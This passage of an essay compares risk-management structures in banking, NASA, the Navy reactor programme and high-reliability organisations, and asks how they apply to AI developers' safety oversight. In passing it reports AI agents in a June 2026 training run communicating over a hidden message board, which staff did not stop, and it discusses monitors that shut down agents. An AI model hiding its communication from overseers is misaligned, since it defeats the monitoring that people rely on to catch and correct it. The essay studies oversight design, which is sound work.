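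Some of their other results are less favourable to central risk functions. Companies that scored high on the index seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted more fully for size, so it is unclear what the risk officers did that helped. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight had a clear effect on its own, so the study doesn't show which part of the arrangement to copy. The researchers also left out of the index whom the risk officer reports to, and inferred independence largely from rank and pay.

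The companies that suffered most in 1998 did not afterwards strengthen their risk management more than the others. This suggests a bad experience alone may not be enough to make a company reform.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines model, which divides risk work among the business, its advisers and internal auditors, had given banks a false sense of security. The commission said the model had blurred responsibility and that risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

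This criticism is compatible with the American results. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of those at financial institutions said they used the model. If nearly every bank uses it, its use can't explain why some banks do better than others. Similarly, every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. The companies differed in how much influence the officer and the board's committee had, and the British commission also found banks lacking in this respect.

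Some critics have proposed a fourth line of government supervisors and outside auditors, who would work closely with the internal auditors. Schuett notes the objection that this would over-complicate the model. An outside line could help when everyone inside answers to the same chief executive, but it would do little for a risk officer whom traders can ignore without consequence.

### Perrow's dilemma

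The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could fully reconcile central and local control in the most dangerous technologies. In a tightly coupled system, such as a nuclear reactor, a fault can spread before people have time to confer, so operators need to follow rules set in advance by a central authority. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers didn't foresee, so those rules will sometimes be wrong, and the people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, and each interferes with the other. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are normal, in the sense that better management can't eliminate them.

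Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, argued that some groups do combine centralised and distributed authority. In routine work they follow rank and procedure. When something unexpected happens, authority moves to whoever knows most about it, even if that person is junior. Shared training makes this possible, because people who have learned the same priorities can make compatible decisions without waiting for orders.

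The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories. It called the ability to switch between centralised and decentralised work the hallmark of a high-reliability organisation. It also accepted a warning from Perrow's side that extra layers of protection make a system more complex and can interact in unexpected ways. For example, two monitors that can each shut down an AI agent might leave a task half finished in a way that neither monitor's designers had tested.

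Columbia also shows that experts don't gain authority just because a rule allows it. NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the engineers who understood the foam couldn't even get a photograph. The Navy's reactor programme makes experts harder to ignore. It encourages minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees with a plan, its leaders consider it their duty to examine the plan critically themselves.

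### How well this fits AI developers

The high-reliability approach of moving authority to the people with expertise works only if someone has that expertise. Sailors on an aircraft carrier handle thousands of landings and know what a bad one looks like. OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run in June 2026, had probably never seen agents use a hidden message board. Giving them authority would not have helped unless they, or someone they could call, understood what such behaviour meant.

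Perrow's dilemma is in one respect easier for AI developers than for the operators of a reactor or an aircraft. Stopping a training run wastes money but usually harms nobody, whereas a pilot cannot pause a landing. A developer can therefore stop the work under a central rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unexplained alarms, and then let local experts investigate without hurrying. This works less well for a product that hospitals or power companies rely on, because switching it off could itself cause harm. Release decisions are even less tightly coupled, because a developer usually has days or weeks to make one. That allows both a central review and objections from the teams.

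BP's experience with reporting lines probably applies to AI companies almost unchanged, because it concerns people's incentives rather than oil. OpenAI's merger of safety and research under one executive raises the same worry as BP's engineers reporting to production managers, although a research executive doesn't have a production target in the same sense.

NASA's proposed technical authority is harder for AI developers to copy. It would own the technical requirements, which for a submarine or a rocket can mostly be stated in terms of known physics. AI developers still disagree about what their tests measure, so an independent authority might have to defend a threshold that is little better than a guess. It could still decide whether to grant exceptions. Even when a threshold is uncertain, Turcotte's objection to programmes that decide their own margins applies directly to Google's freedom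 to change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it.

The Navy's methods also rely on stability. Its reactor chief serves at least eight years, while OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for one year and major models come out a few months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are therefore the wrong source of techniques. It recommends finance instead, where each type of risk has one owner and the owners meet regularly as a committee to look for new threats. That would suit a company such as OpenAI, which already has separate leads for biology, cyber and self-improvement. But the article cites no evidence that such committees reduce risk, and working in a fast-moving field did not keep banks from their worst crisis in decades.

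AI developers also face attackers who adapt to their defences, a problem reactor crews mostly do not have. An AI company's central unit would therefore need to keep testing for new attacks as well as checking compliance.

Nobody could yet repeat Ellul and Yerramilli's study for AI. It compared 72 companies through a financial crisis, with up to 16 years of data on each. Only twelve AI developers had published a safety framework by 2025, and the oldest framework dates from September 2023, so there are fewer than 40 company-years of data in total. Developers can partly make up for the lack of data by learning from one another's accidents, as the Navy did when it taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the loss of Challenger. Anthropic, for example, found its own breaches by searching its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

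The bank results also concern losses to a bank's own shareholders, who have a reason to limit them, while the worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on outsiders. Even among banks, Ellul and Yerramilli found that a higher score on their risk management index was linked to higher share returns only in the crisis years. If AI investors behave the same way, a developer that pays for a powerful risk function will get little credit from them until something has gone badly wrong.
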